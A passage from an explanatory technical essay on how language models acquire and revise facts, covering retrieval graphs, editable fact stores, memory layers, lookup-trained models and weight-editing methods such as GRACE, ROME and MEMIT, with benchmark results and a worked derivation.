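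One test question asks which county contains the birthplace of the footballer Erik Hort. Ordinary vector retrieval, which compares the question with each passage directly, ranked Hort's page first, followed by pages about Horton Park and Hertfordshire. HippoRAG 2 found the triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello) and ranked the page about Montebello, which names the county, third.

But the walker spends most of its time close to the starting points, so a passage about Eastmere's river would outrank the membership list even though it doesn't help answer the question. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 questions for which the top five passages did not include everything needed. In half of them, the search failed even though at least half of the starting names came from the right passages. Filtering also increased the number of questions with no name from a needed passage among their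 triples, from seven to 26. Gaps in the graph were rarely the cause, since only two questions had no name from a needed passage within one link of the starting points.

### Better answers from a fixed collection

The researchers tested HippoRAG 2 on 5,417 questions from seven sets. They scored each answer by F1, which combines the share of its words that are right with the share of the right words that it includes. If the right answer is "Rockland County", "Rockland County, New York" scores 67 out of 100, because half its words are right and none are missing.

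Llama 3.3 70B averaged 38.4 without retrieval, 57.0 with the best plain vector retrieval and 59.8 with HippoRAG 2. Using a graph does not guarantee an improvement over vector retrieval. GraphRAG, which builds a graph and has a language model summarize clusters of related entries, averaged 49.6. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to noise in the generated text.

About 60% of HippoRAG 2's advantage over plain vector retrieval came from one question set, 2WikiMultihopQA, where it scored 71.0 against 61.5. Those questions require a model to combine facts from several passages. On the two sets of simple factual questions, the advantage was 1.4 and 0.5 points.

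All these tests used fixed collections. The researchers never replaced or withdrew a fact and asked again, so the results show that a graph can help a model find and combine facts, but not that the model would give the new answer when a fact changes, for example after an election.

### What statements leave out

HippoRAG 2 is also an incomplete test of whether separate statements are enough, because the model that answers reads the original passages and the triples only help to find them. The triples also missed some information useful for finding them. When the researchers removed the passage nodes and searched only the graph of names, the share of needed passages that appeared in the top five results fell from 87.1% to 81.0% across three sets of questions that combine several facts. It fell from 74.7% to 63.7% on one set, MuSiQue, but hardly changed on another, 2WikiMultihopQA.

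Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, compared the two kinds of store directly. They had models answer questions about long conversations, using either stored passages or short facts that a language model had extracted from them. On questions whose answers had not changed, using short facts instead of passages lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 82.7% for Mixtral 8x7B and from 84.4% to 82.6% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers attribute the drop to imperfect paraphrasing, but point out that short facts are easier to edit.

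Richer statements can do better than passages, at least for questions with short answers. *PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the answering model only stored statements. For each document, a language model writes a small network of people, places and events, and attaches facts to it as short questions with answers. One entry might be "Who won Eastmere's 2026 election?" with the answer "Tom Beck". To find the party of Eastmere's mayor, another model first splits the question into "Who is Eastmere's mayor?" and "What is that person's party?" The program looks up the first answer and inserts it into the second question.

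An early mistake would spoil every later step, so Panini follows up to five chains of answers at once. It scores each chain by the geometric mean of how well its entries match the questions. In one example, the question is when the mother of Lothair II, a medieval king, died. The chain through Ermengarde of Tours has match scores of 0.92 and 0.94, so its overall score is √(0.92 × 0.94) = 0.93. A rival chain through Ermengarde of Hesbaye has match scores of 0.78 and 0.93, so Panini ranks it lower, with an overall score of 0.85.

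Panini averaged 56.1 on six of the seven sets used for HippoRAG 2, against 53.3 for HippoRAG 2 and 50.6 for the best plain vector retrieval. These averages count each set equally and come from a different answering model, so they can't be compared with the 59.8 above. Panini's prompts averaged 320 tokens, less than half the length of those for plain retrieval. Like HippoRAG 2, Panini was tested on fixed collections with no revised facts.

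Rajesh and colleagues also tested whether models decline to answer when the collection lacks adequate support for an answer, as a system must after an editor removes a fact. With Panini, the model averaged 79.9 on answerable questions and declined 72.8% of the unanswerable ones, so it still answered more than a quarter of them. HippoRAG 2 scored 72.5 and declined 58.5%. Simple keyword search led to the most refusals, 79.1%, but scored only 36.4 on answerable questions.

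On the missing set, which is about whole novels, HippoRAG 2 scored 25.9 and plain vector retrieval scored 25.7, so linking names gave almost no help with understanding a long story. The evidence for the first premise is therefore good for facts that fit in a short answer, but weak for material whose meaning depends on how the parts of a long text relate.

### Rewriting the store when the news changes

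ERASE, the system by Li and colleagues, stores facts as sentences, each with a record of when it was true, and updates this store whenever a document arrives. Suppose the store contains "Ana Ruiz is mayor of Eastmere" and an article reports Tom Beck's victory. ERASE retrieves the stored facts most similar to the article, and a language model classifies each one as supported, contradicted or unaffected by the article. The model either marks a contradicted fact as false from then on or rewrites it, in this case as "Tom Beck is mayor of Eastmere". It then extracts further facts from the article and adds them to the store.

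To test the system, the researchers built a benchmark called CLARK. One part has 1,149 news articles and 1,409 questions whose answers changed between November 2021 and April 2024. The other has 100 artificial conversations between people whose jobs and hobbies change. The researchers report that ERASE raised accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral and by 6 to 10 with Llama 3 8B, compared with ordinary retrieval of passages. The benefit depended on how often an answer had changed. Mixtral's results on conversations that stated every change outright were:

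| Changes to the answer | Stored passages | Stored facts | Stored facts with ERASE | Whole conversation in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 82.7% | 82.0% | 88.8% |
| One | 56.7% | 51.5% | 59.1% | 71.6% |
| Two or more | 50.9% | 52.7% | 57.9% | 75.7% |

The last column is relevant to the third premise. The whole conversation was in the prompt, so retrieval could not miss anything, yet accuracy was still 13 to 17 points lower for answers that had changed. Some of the errors must therefore occur because the model failed to identify which statement was current. Mixtral is now an old model, and newer ones may do this better.

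ERASE did not help when a change had consequences that nobody stated. For example, if Bob says he has changed companies, his list of colleagues changes too. On questions of this kind whose answers had changed once, Mixtral scored 20.9% with stored passages and 20.1% with ERASE. ERASE searches for facts similar to the new document, so it can miss facts that need changing but don't resemble it. A database with explicit rules would follow the links from Bob's job to his colleagues, but ERASE doesn't record which facts depend on which.

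Updating also took about 42,000 tokens for each new piece of conversation, compared with 1,700 for answering a question. This is worthwhile if questions far outnumber new documents. Li and colleagues also warn that the editing model's mistakes could build up over many thousands of documents, much as NELL's did.

Newer benchmarks test other aspects of changing facts. ChronoScope (2026) tests whether a model keeps track of the period under discussion, using 1.4 million series of questions based on Wikidata. After "Who was mayor of Eastmere in 2024?", "Which party was that?" still refers to 2024, but "And who is it now?" refers to the present. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan used ChronoScope as one of the four benchmarks for their system DYNA. STALE (2026) tests whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, detect that later observations have made a memory invalid. Ai (2026),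 in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, argues that many benchmarks for agents' memory are still too narrow and lack well-defined scoring.

### Forgetting with frozen weights

Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan's claim that a frozen model protects DYNA from forgetting does not extend to its answers, which got worse in their own tests. After ten batches of new events, accuracy on questions about early events had fallen by 1.70 percentage points. It fell by 3.71 points with plain retrieval and by 34.81 with fine-tuning. (Another set of averages in the same paper puts the losses at 1.12 points for DYNA and 18.42 for fine-tuning.)

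DYNA can lose old events through the graph itself. As the graph grows, early events compete with more others, and the event DYNA ranked first was relevant to the question only 21% of the time. To keep the graph manageable, DYNA also deletes events that are too old or have too few links, and a frozen model can't restore them.

Li and colleagues found a larger loss. They asked Mixtral questions about the start of their news collection, first when the store held only the early articles, then after it had taken in the rest. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 58.2% with ordinary retrieval and from 85.9% to 64.8% with ERASE. The model's weights were frozen throughout, so users can get wrong answers to questions the system once answered correctly even when there is no forgetting in the weights.

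Pattichis and Dovrolis (2026), in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems*, argue that a memory should forget some things. In their design, Memini, each link in a graph has a fast weight and a slow one. When a document mentions two things together, the fast weight of their link rises, then soon fades. Repeated mentions build up the slow weight, which keeps the fast one from fading completely. They describe this as an early design "without experimental evaluation". They did check the link weights on 13 Wikipedia articles about COVID-19, but did not test question answering.

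How often people mention a fact is a poor guide to whether it is still true. A newspaper might report Tom Beck's birthplace only once, but his birthplace will never change. Years of articles about Mayor Ruiz would leave a strong link between her and Eastmere for some time after she lost office. Memini's links have no labels, so the link could not show that she is a former mayor.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

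Even when retrieval supplies a new fact, a model may give the old answer from its weights. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* measures how often a model follows the prompt in such cases, and presents LightEdit, a method that makes it do so more often. LightEdit stores new facts outside the model, retrieves up to five for each question, and uses a small trained model to pick the relevant ones. It then lowers the score of the token that would begin the old answer. If the old answer begins with "Ana", at a probability of 50%, and the new one with "Tom", at 45%, a small reduction makes "Tom" the more likely start, and the rest of the name usually follows.

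The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 new facts from zsRE, a standard set of factual questions. The model gave the new answer 28.5% of the time without the selected facts in its prompt and 89.8% of the time with them. Suppressing the old answer raised this to 95.4%. Suppression can't supply a fact that retrieval missed, so more than half of the remaining errors had come from the model's preference for another answer.

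Stronger suppression lowered accuracy to 86.9% at two and a half times the best setting, below the result with no suppression. Penalizing every token of the old answer also lowered accuracy, to 84.8%. Such a penalty can count against the right answer when the two answers share a token. If Tom Hale had been mayor before Tom Beck, for example, a penalty on "Tom" would apply to both names.

In another set, Counterfact, the new facts are false statements that contradict what the model learned in training. When questions matched the stored wording, the model followed its prompt 98% of the time even without suppression. When they were reworded, it did so only 73% of the time without suppression and more than 81% with it. Some of the failures on reworded questions may come from the selection step rather than from the model.

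The selection step raised the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same as before from 46% to 99.8%. Without it, the prompt contained retrieved facts that had nothing to do with the question. Retrieval can therefore also cause interference, because an irrelevant fact in the prompt can change the answer.

It is hard to predict which irrelevant material will make a model less accurate. Ai describes a study in which passages that ranked highly but lacked the answer reduced accuracy, while adding random passages improved it by up to 35% in some set-ups. Models also tend to use information best when it comes near the beginning or end of a long prompt. A program that ranks passages by relevance alone may therefore not arrange them in the most helpful way for the model.

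### When a conclusion loses one of its supports

In the reception example, a database keeps Ben Cole on the guest list after his wife loses office, because his council seat also qualifies him. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests whether language models do the same.

In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority. The answer is still B, because B also has the highest score. In other cases another candidate has the highest score, and the answer should change. They ran this task and three others on ten open models with between 4 and 32 billion weights. One of the others, bAbI, involves keeping track of a changing situation, and the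 remaining two involve logical inference. The table gives average accuracy:

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
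| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

In the candidate task, the models gave up a correct answer more than half the time, apparently because they took the withdrawal of a reason to mean that the conclusion was withdrawn too. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer helped a great deal but did not solve the problem. In some of their written reasoning, the models excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. When the answer should have stayed the same, Llama 3.1 8B was right 91% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17%. Much larger models might do better.

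Park and colleagues also told five of the models to review the remaining evidence. When the answer should have stayed the same, this raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average. Fine-tuning on examples of the candidate task worked far better on that task, where all five models reached nearly 99% accuracy or more in such cases. But it raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned the pattern of the candidate task rather than a general way of reconsidering evidence.

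The withdrawn statement and the model's earlier answer stayed in the conversation throughout. A system that builds a new prompt for every question can avoid this problem by leaving out whatever an editor has deleted. The problem is harder to avoid in a long conversation, or when an agent has already used the statement in a plan.

### Whether a growing store counts as learning

Adding a fact to a model's external store can let the model answer a question it previously got wrong and combine the new fact with old ones. If learning means gaining such abilities, the model and store together have learned. Rajesh and colleagues defend this view. They also think that a store, unlike weights, lets people check an individual record, trace it to its source, and correct or remove it. Li and colleagues similarly point out that people can inspect every change ERASE makes to its store. But if someone plants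 a false statement in the store, it can spread through later updates.

Pattichis and Dovrolis use a stricter standard, under which a memory is "learning" only if it reorganizes itself in response to experience. They call a memory that only grows "accumulating". By this standard, HippoRAG 2 is accumulating, because its links don't grow stronger or weaker as evidence comes in, and processing a thousand election reports doesn't make it better at interpreting the next one.

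The retraction experiment partly supports this objection. Any store could hold an instruction to review the remaining evidence, but that instruction made little difference, while training on examples changed the models' behaviour substantially. At least some habits of reasoning seem to require a change in the weights. However, Ai points out that agents already build libraries of reusable skills, which they can retrieve like any other entry. The model still has to be able to apply them.

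A store also has to be searched for every answer. LightEdit's retrieval and selection added less than 0.02 seconds to an answer, compared with 0.18 seconds for the fastest method in the same test. DYNA took 0.9 seconds to search a graph of 10,000 events, which its developers consider too slow for some uses. A more basic limit is that a program can retrieve a fact only if something prompts it to search for that fact. A doctor who has learned about a rare side effect may think of it when a patient describes an unrelated complaint, but a search based on the patient's words might never find it.

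Both camps still see a role for training. Rajesh and colleagues suggest using the store to identify facts worth moving into the weights, such as those about people and places that come up repeatedly. Ai also proposes research on methods that update the weights and the store together. Moving facts into the weights would bring these systems closer to the 1995 theory in which a fast-learning hippocampus trains a slow-learning neocortex. It would also expose those facts to interference, and if one later changed, someone would have to correct it in both the store and the weights.

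## Separate memory slots inside the network

A network can reserve some of its weights for each fact, or for a small group of facts, and use them only when a question is about those facts. This gives facts some of the separation they have in a knowledge graph. But a graph finds a fact by an exact match, while the network has to use a vector to determine whether a question is about a stored fact. Accepting looser matches catches more rewordings of a question but also disturbs more of the network's other answers.

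### One entry for each correction

GRACE, the strictest of these designs, leaves all of a model's weights unchanged and attaches a list of corrections to one layer (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, *Aging with GRACE*). Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that reached the layer when the model gave the wrong answer. The value is the vector the layer should output instead, adjusted over 100 training steps until the model answers correctly. When a new question arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the question's vector lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output at the last token of the question. Otherwise the layer works as before.

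Suppose the model still names Ana Ruiz as mayor of Eastmere, and an editor stores "Tom Beck" as the answer to "Who is the mayor of Eastmere?" The vector for "Who runs Eastmere?" lies 2 units from the key. The model already answers "Who is the mayor of Westmere?" correctly with "Ida Holt", but the vector for that question lies only 1.5 units from the key, because the question shares more words with the stored one.

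| Question | Distance from key | Radius 1 | Radius 3 | Radius 3, then a correction for Westmere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the mayor of Eastmere? | 0 | Beck | Beck | Beck |
| Who runs Eastmere? | 2 | Ruiz (wrong) | Beck | Ruiz (wrong) |
| Who is the mayor of Westmere? | 1.5 | Holt | Beck (wrong) | Holt |

No radius gets all three right, because the unrelated question is closer to the key than the rewording is. In the last column, someone has noticed the mistake about Westmere and stored "Ida Holt" for it. The new key lies inside the old one's radius but has a different answer, so GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between the keys, or 0.75. "Who runs Eastmere?" now falls outside both, and the model names Ruiz again. The correction about Westmere has undone part of the Eastmere edit, even though the Eastmere entry still has the same key and value.

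If a nearby key has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius instead of adding an entry. In a test on a version of T5 with 60 million weights, 1,000 edits needed only 137 entries. The edited model had an F1 score of 96 on the edits and 69 on old questions, down from 72 before editing. In runs of 3,000 edits, a starting radius of 3 helped more with unseen rewordings than a radius of 0.1, but the smaller radius preserved old answers better.

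GRACE has retrieved the stored edit for far fewer reworded questions in larger models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest in *WISE* that this is because a single token's vector may poorly represent a question's meaning.

An editor can read through GRACE's list and undo a correction by deleting its entry. The model then answers "Ana Ruiz" again, because that answer is still stored in the weights. Deleting a triple from a knowledge graph, by contrast, leaves no answer.

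*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) stores the answers as text. Its program looks for the stored question most similar to the new one, and a small classifier estimates whether the stored answer applies. If it does, the program mixes that answer into the model's probabilities with a weight of 0.8. Each token of the answer then has a probability of at least 80%, so the model copies the answer exactly.

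They tested this on two models, storing in each 200 facts that it had previously got wrong. Accuracy on those facts rose to 100% for one model and 99.5% for the other. Only one of 400 previously correct answers changed. The release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* went from 2017 to "May 11, 2018". The test questions had the same wording as the stored ones, so the results don't show whether the models would answer reworded questions correctly. The researchers expect more false matches as the store grows.

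They also tried using a trained part of the network to set the store's weight. With the same facts in the store, this raised scores on three sets of questions by about one point, compared with about eight for the separate classifier. That part had trained while the store was empty or nearly empty, and had learned to give it almost no weight.

### A side copy of one layer

WISE allows more sharing between edits. It copies a weight matrix from one of the model's later layers and trains all edits into the copy, leaving the original intact. For each question, WISE measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's. Training makes this difference large for edited questions and small for unrelated ones, and the model uses the copy only when the difference exceeds a threshold. Without this part of the training, the share of unrelated questions whose answers stayed the same after 1,000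 edits fell from 100% to 72%.

To limit interference within the copy, WISE divides the edits into groups and trains each group on its own random selection of weights. If each selection covers 20% of the matrix, any two share about 4% of the matrix's weights (0.2 × 0.2). The results were best when about 3% of the weights belonged to every group, rather than when the overlap was smallest. The researchers think these shared weights help WISE merge the groups into one matrix.

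WISE can also keep several copies and choose one for each question. After 3,000 edits, its average score for edited, reworded and unrelated questions was 73%. The score rose to 82% when the researchers specified which copy to use. Many of the errors therefore came from failing to find a fact that the model had stored.

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) adds a matrix of zeros beside the original one. Each edit changes only some of the added matrix's columns, and the strongest signals entering the layer determine which. Suppose the layer has eight signals, and signals 1, 4 and 6 are strongest for the question about Eastmere's mayor. A fixed shuffle assigns these to columns 5, 2 and 8, and the edit changes only those three. For "Who runs Eastmere?", the strongest signals might be 1, 4 and 7, which lead to columns 5, 2 and 3. Two of the three columns match the stored edit. If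 that exceeds the threshold, the model uses the edit's own columns, 5, 2 and 8. If too few columns match any edit, the model ignores the added matrix.

In Llama 3 8B, each edit uses 4,096 of 14,336 columns. Two random selections of that size would have about 1,170 columns in common, so the edits are far from separate. With fewer columns, the model stored edits less accurately, and with more, the edits overwrote each other. MEMOIR's accuracy on zsRE declined slowly as the edits accumulated:

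| Edits made | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 85% | 100% |
| 7,000 | 92% | 85% | 99% |
| 15,000 | 87% | 78% | 98% |

After 15,000 edits, GRACE still answered 99% of the edited questions correctly, but only 28% of the reworded ones. MEMOIR does better on rewordings partly because it identifies the matching edit and then uses that edit's columns. Removing this matching step lowered its accuracy after 1,000 edits from 85% to 77% on reworded questions and from 100% to 68% on unrelated ones.

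The figures for unrelated questions probably overstate how well WISE and MEMOIR preserve other facts. The tests of WISE took these questions from Natural Questions, a different collection from the one used for the edits, and MEMOIR's evaluation followed the same approach. Such questions are easier to tell apart from the edits than closely related ones would be, such as a question about the mayor of the next town after an edit about one town's mayor.

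### A table with a million slots

A memory layer builds the separation into the network itself. It replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with a large table of trainable keys and values. For each token, the layer picks the few slots whose keys best match the incoming vector, turns the match scores into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted sum of the slots' values. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) made such tables fast to search by building each key from two halves. With 1,000 versions of each half, there are a million possible keys, but the layer needs to compare the incoming vector with only 2,000 halves to narrow the search to a few candidates. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) reports tables with several million slots.

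Mixture-of-experts models also use only part of their weights for each token. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes mixture-of-experts layers, which select which computations to perform, from memories such as the recent Engram design, which select which stored entries to read.

Questions interfere in a memory layer only through the slots they share. Suppose the layer's output for the question about Eastmere's mayor is 70% slot A and 30% slot B, and its output for the question about Westmere's mayor is 40% slot B and 60% slot C. Training the values on Eastmere, at a learning rate of 1, changes the output for Westmere by 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4) times the error. That product is the overlap from the two-weight memory. If training changes only slot A, the overlap is zero.

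Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, developed a way to find slots like A. They use TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find the words most distinctive of a document:

score = share of the new text's lookups that go to the slot × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)).

Each slot's score is its share of the lookups multiplied by ln((N + 1)/(n + 1)), where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that receives 3% of the lookups but appears in every ordinary batch scores 0.03 × ln(1) = 0. Such a slot probably helps with grammar or something equally general. A slot that receives 1% of the lookups and appears in only nine ordinary batches scores 0.01 × ln(1,001/10) = 0.046. Training changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots.

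They tested this on a model with 1.3 billion weights and a table of a million slots. They taught it 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, one fact at a time, using many rewordings of each and changing 500 slots per step. They then measured forgetting with Natural Questions, which was not part of the training:

| Method | Fall in F1 on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
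| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. A memory layer alone did not prevent forgetting. The model forgot more when training changed every slot it used, or when the researchers chose slots based only on their use in the new text.

These slots don't correspond to single facts. Typically, between 100 and 500 slots were active both for a question and for all the training sentences about its answer, although changing 25 was sometimes enough to teach the fact. Because the question and the training sentences share slots, a model trained on statements can answer a question with different wording. Clearing one slot, however, can't remove the fact.

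Later tests on a smaller model were less favourable. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward networks in the already trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with memory layers. This damaged the model, and they had to retrain the new layers on general examples before teaching it anything new. They also compared TF-IDF with another way of choosing slots, and which one caused less forgetting depended on the set of questions.

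The same group then trained a model of this kind on medical exam questions. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse updates raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and kept two measures of earlier abilities within about one point of their starting values. LoRA and full fine-tuning learned more but also forgot more. Lin and colleagues did not find this trade-off, perhaps because their larger model had its memory layer from the start of training.

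Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural choice for facts like these. They hope to extend their method to skills such as programming, where it is unclear what a system would retrieve.

### Models trained to look facts up

GRACE leaves "Ana Ruiz" in the weights because the model learned that answer before anyone attached the list. A limited memory language model is meant never to learn it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced these models as "large memory" language models in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They had a language model go through Wikipedia, mark the specific facts and insert a database lookup for each. A sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, contains a lookup for his date of birth and the value it returns, 15 August 1769.

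They then trained new models on this text but left the returned values out of the loss, so the models weren't trained to predict the date at that point. The models still learn to write the lookup and to continue the sentence once they have the value, so they learn grammar and how to use facts with less pressure to memorize them. The facts are stored in a database of 54.6 million triples.

With this database, a model with 382 million weights wrote short biographies in which 31.9% of the statements were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. The two models scored about the same on tests of language understanding.

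To test deletion, the researchers used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and removed the database entries for 5% of the material. The model's answers about the removed material then showed no statistically significant difference from those of a model that had never trained on it. The model did as well as before on everything else, whereas a leading method that removes facts by further training made its model worse overall.

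Deleting a fact from the database may still leave traces of it in the model's weights. With the database switched off, the 382-million-weight model correctly completed 38.5% of a set of factual statements, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of these answers are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, but the researchers acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights. A lookup also accepts any entry similar enough to the query, so after someone deletes the entry for Eastmere's mayor, the database could return the entry for Westmere's mayor instead, much as GRACE does when its radius is too wide.

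Written lookups also limit what a model can find, because each fact has to fit a triple and each query has to resemble the stored wording. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, let the model search with its own internal vector instead and store each value as a short piece of text. They trained models with 360 million weights on Wikipedia and tested them on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and PopQA, which covers lesser-known people and things:

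| Model | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 16.2 |
| Lookup by written query | 5.6 | 26.6 |
| Lookup by vector | 21.2 | 46.5 |
| Lookup by vector, database off | 0.7 | 13.5 |

The score of 21.2 is close to that of GPT-4o mini, a far more broadly trained model from OpenAI. The researchers also built a larger database of about 2.2 billion entries from Wikipedia and other web pages. With it, the model predicted the text of general web pages much better than with a database of 240 million entries. It did only slightly worse on simple encyclopedia articles, which didn't need the extra entries.

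Most of the remaining errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. The model also sometimes failed to look anything up, and forcing it to do so raised some scores by up to 9.3 points.

It is unclear how much this kind of training would help larger models. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) covers ordinary retrieval in models with 30 million to 3 billion weights. Retrieval increased the probability of the right answer most in small models with little training, but it increased accuracy most in larger models with more training. *KARLA* (2026) describes a related approach that generates the training text from an existing knowledge base.

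Searching by vector also makes the database depend on the model's weights. Feldman and colleagues compute every key by running the finished model over the text. If someone later fine-tunes the model to teach it a new skill, its vectors change but the stored keys don't, so the model may no longer find facts that are still in the database. The researchers leave open how to adapt the keys after fine-tuning.

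## Changing a single fact in trained weights

Knowledge editing can also change weights that the model already uses, without memory slots or a database. Current methods can make a model give a chosen new answer nearly every time someone asks the edited question. They work less well when the question is asked in another form, and experiments suggest that the old fact often stays in the model.

### Four tests of an edit

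An edit changes a triple (subject, relation, old object) into (subject, relation, new object), such as (Eastmere, mayor, Ana Ruiz) into (Eastmere, mayor, Tom Beck). A language model has no triple to replace, so researchers judge an edit by the answers the model gives afterwards. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define four tests:

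| Test | Example question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the mayor of Eastmere? | Tom Beck |
| Generalization | Who runs Eastmere? | Tom Beck |
| Locality | Who is the mayor of Westmere? | The same as before the edit |
| Portability | Which party does Eastmere's mayor belong to? | The Liberals |

Each score is the share of questions that the model passes. Under this definition of locality, a model that gave a wrong answer about Westmere before the edit must give the same wrong answer after it. Many studies count correct answers instead and call the test specificity. Portability covers the knock-on facts, and Ren and colleagues point out that many studies leave it out. Some studies also check fluency, because a badly edited model may keep repeating the new answer.

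Few of the unrelated questions in zsRE are about subjects similar to the edited one, a weakness they share with the questions used to test WISE and MEMOIR. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced Counterfact, a set of 21,919 false facts with questions about similar subjects. An edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, for example, should leave other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The facts are false so that the model is unlikely to favour them before the edit.

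### Tracing a fact through the network

Before changing any weights, an editor has to decide which ones. Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing, which runs the same sentence through a model three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its internal vectors.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
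3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but put back one vector from the clean run, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

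Each layer has a feed-forward network and an attention part, which passes information between tokens. Restoring the feed-forward outputs at that token across ten consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then carries the information to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

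Methods that choose weights in this way and then compute a change to them go by the name locate-then-edit.

### ROME: an exact answer with the least disturbance

The second weight matrix W of a feed-forward network maps a key k to a value Wk. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes W in one layer so that it maps the key for Eastmere to a value that makes the model answer "Tom Beck".

The program computes the key by running texts that end in "Eastmere" through the model and averaging the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name. It then searches for the value v, an output vector that makes the model continue "The mayor of Eastmere is" with "Tom Beck". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Eastmere is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes Eastmere as a town. Because the key represents only the subject, the value has to contain all the information about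 the mayor.

The remaining task is to find a change to the matrix, Δ, that makes the new answer exact:

Δk = v − Wk.

Many matrices satisfy this equation. ROME picks the one that disturbs the old keys least. The change alters the output for an old key kᵢ by Δkᵢ, so the quantity to minimize is the sum of the squared lengths of these vectors over all old keys. (The derivation assumes that W already fits the old keys as well as any matrix could. Minimizing the disturbance then also minimizes the total error on them.)

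The sum depends on the old keys only through the matrix C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, where kᵢᵀ is the key written as a row. C is the covariance of the old keys, measured from zero instead of their average, and it is large in the directions where the old keys have the largest components. Nobody has a list of all the old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The standard method for minimizing under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives ΔC = Λkᵀ for some vector Λ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and substituting this into the first equation determines Λ. The complete rule is

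new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying the key by C⁻¹ shrinks it in directions where old keys tend to have large components and stretches it in the others. Most of the change to the weights therefore affects few old keys.

The two-weight memory shows the effect. With w = (1, 0), it returns 1 for Eastmere, whose key is (1, 0). An editor wants it to return −1 for Westmere, whose key is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose C has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so old keys use the second direction much less than the first. The calculation runs:

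- C⁻¹k = (0.6 / 1, 0.8 / 0.1) = (0.6, 8)
- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 6.76
- Λ = (−1 − 0.6) / 6.76 = −0.237
- new w = (1, 0) − 0.237 × (0.6, 8) = (0.86, −1.89)

The memory now returns −1 for Westmere, apart from rounding, and 0.86 for Eastmere. A plain training step also got Westmere right but lowered Eastmere to 0.04. However, this edit makes a larger change in the second direction, −1.89 instead of −1.28, which would hurt any old fact whose key lay in that direction.

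### MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. It places the new keys side by side in a matrix K and the errors to correct in a matrix R. The update is

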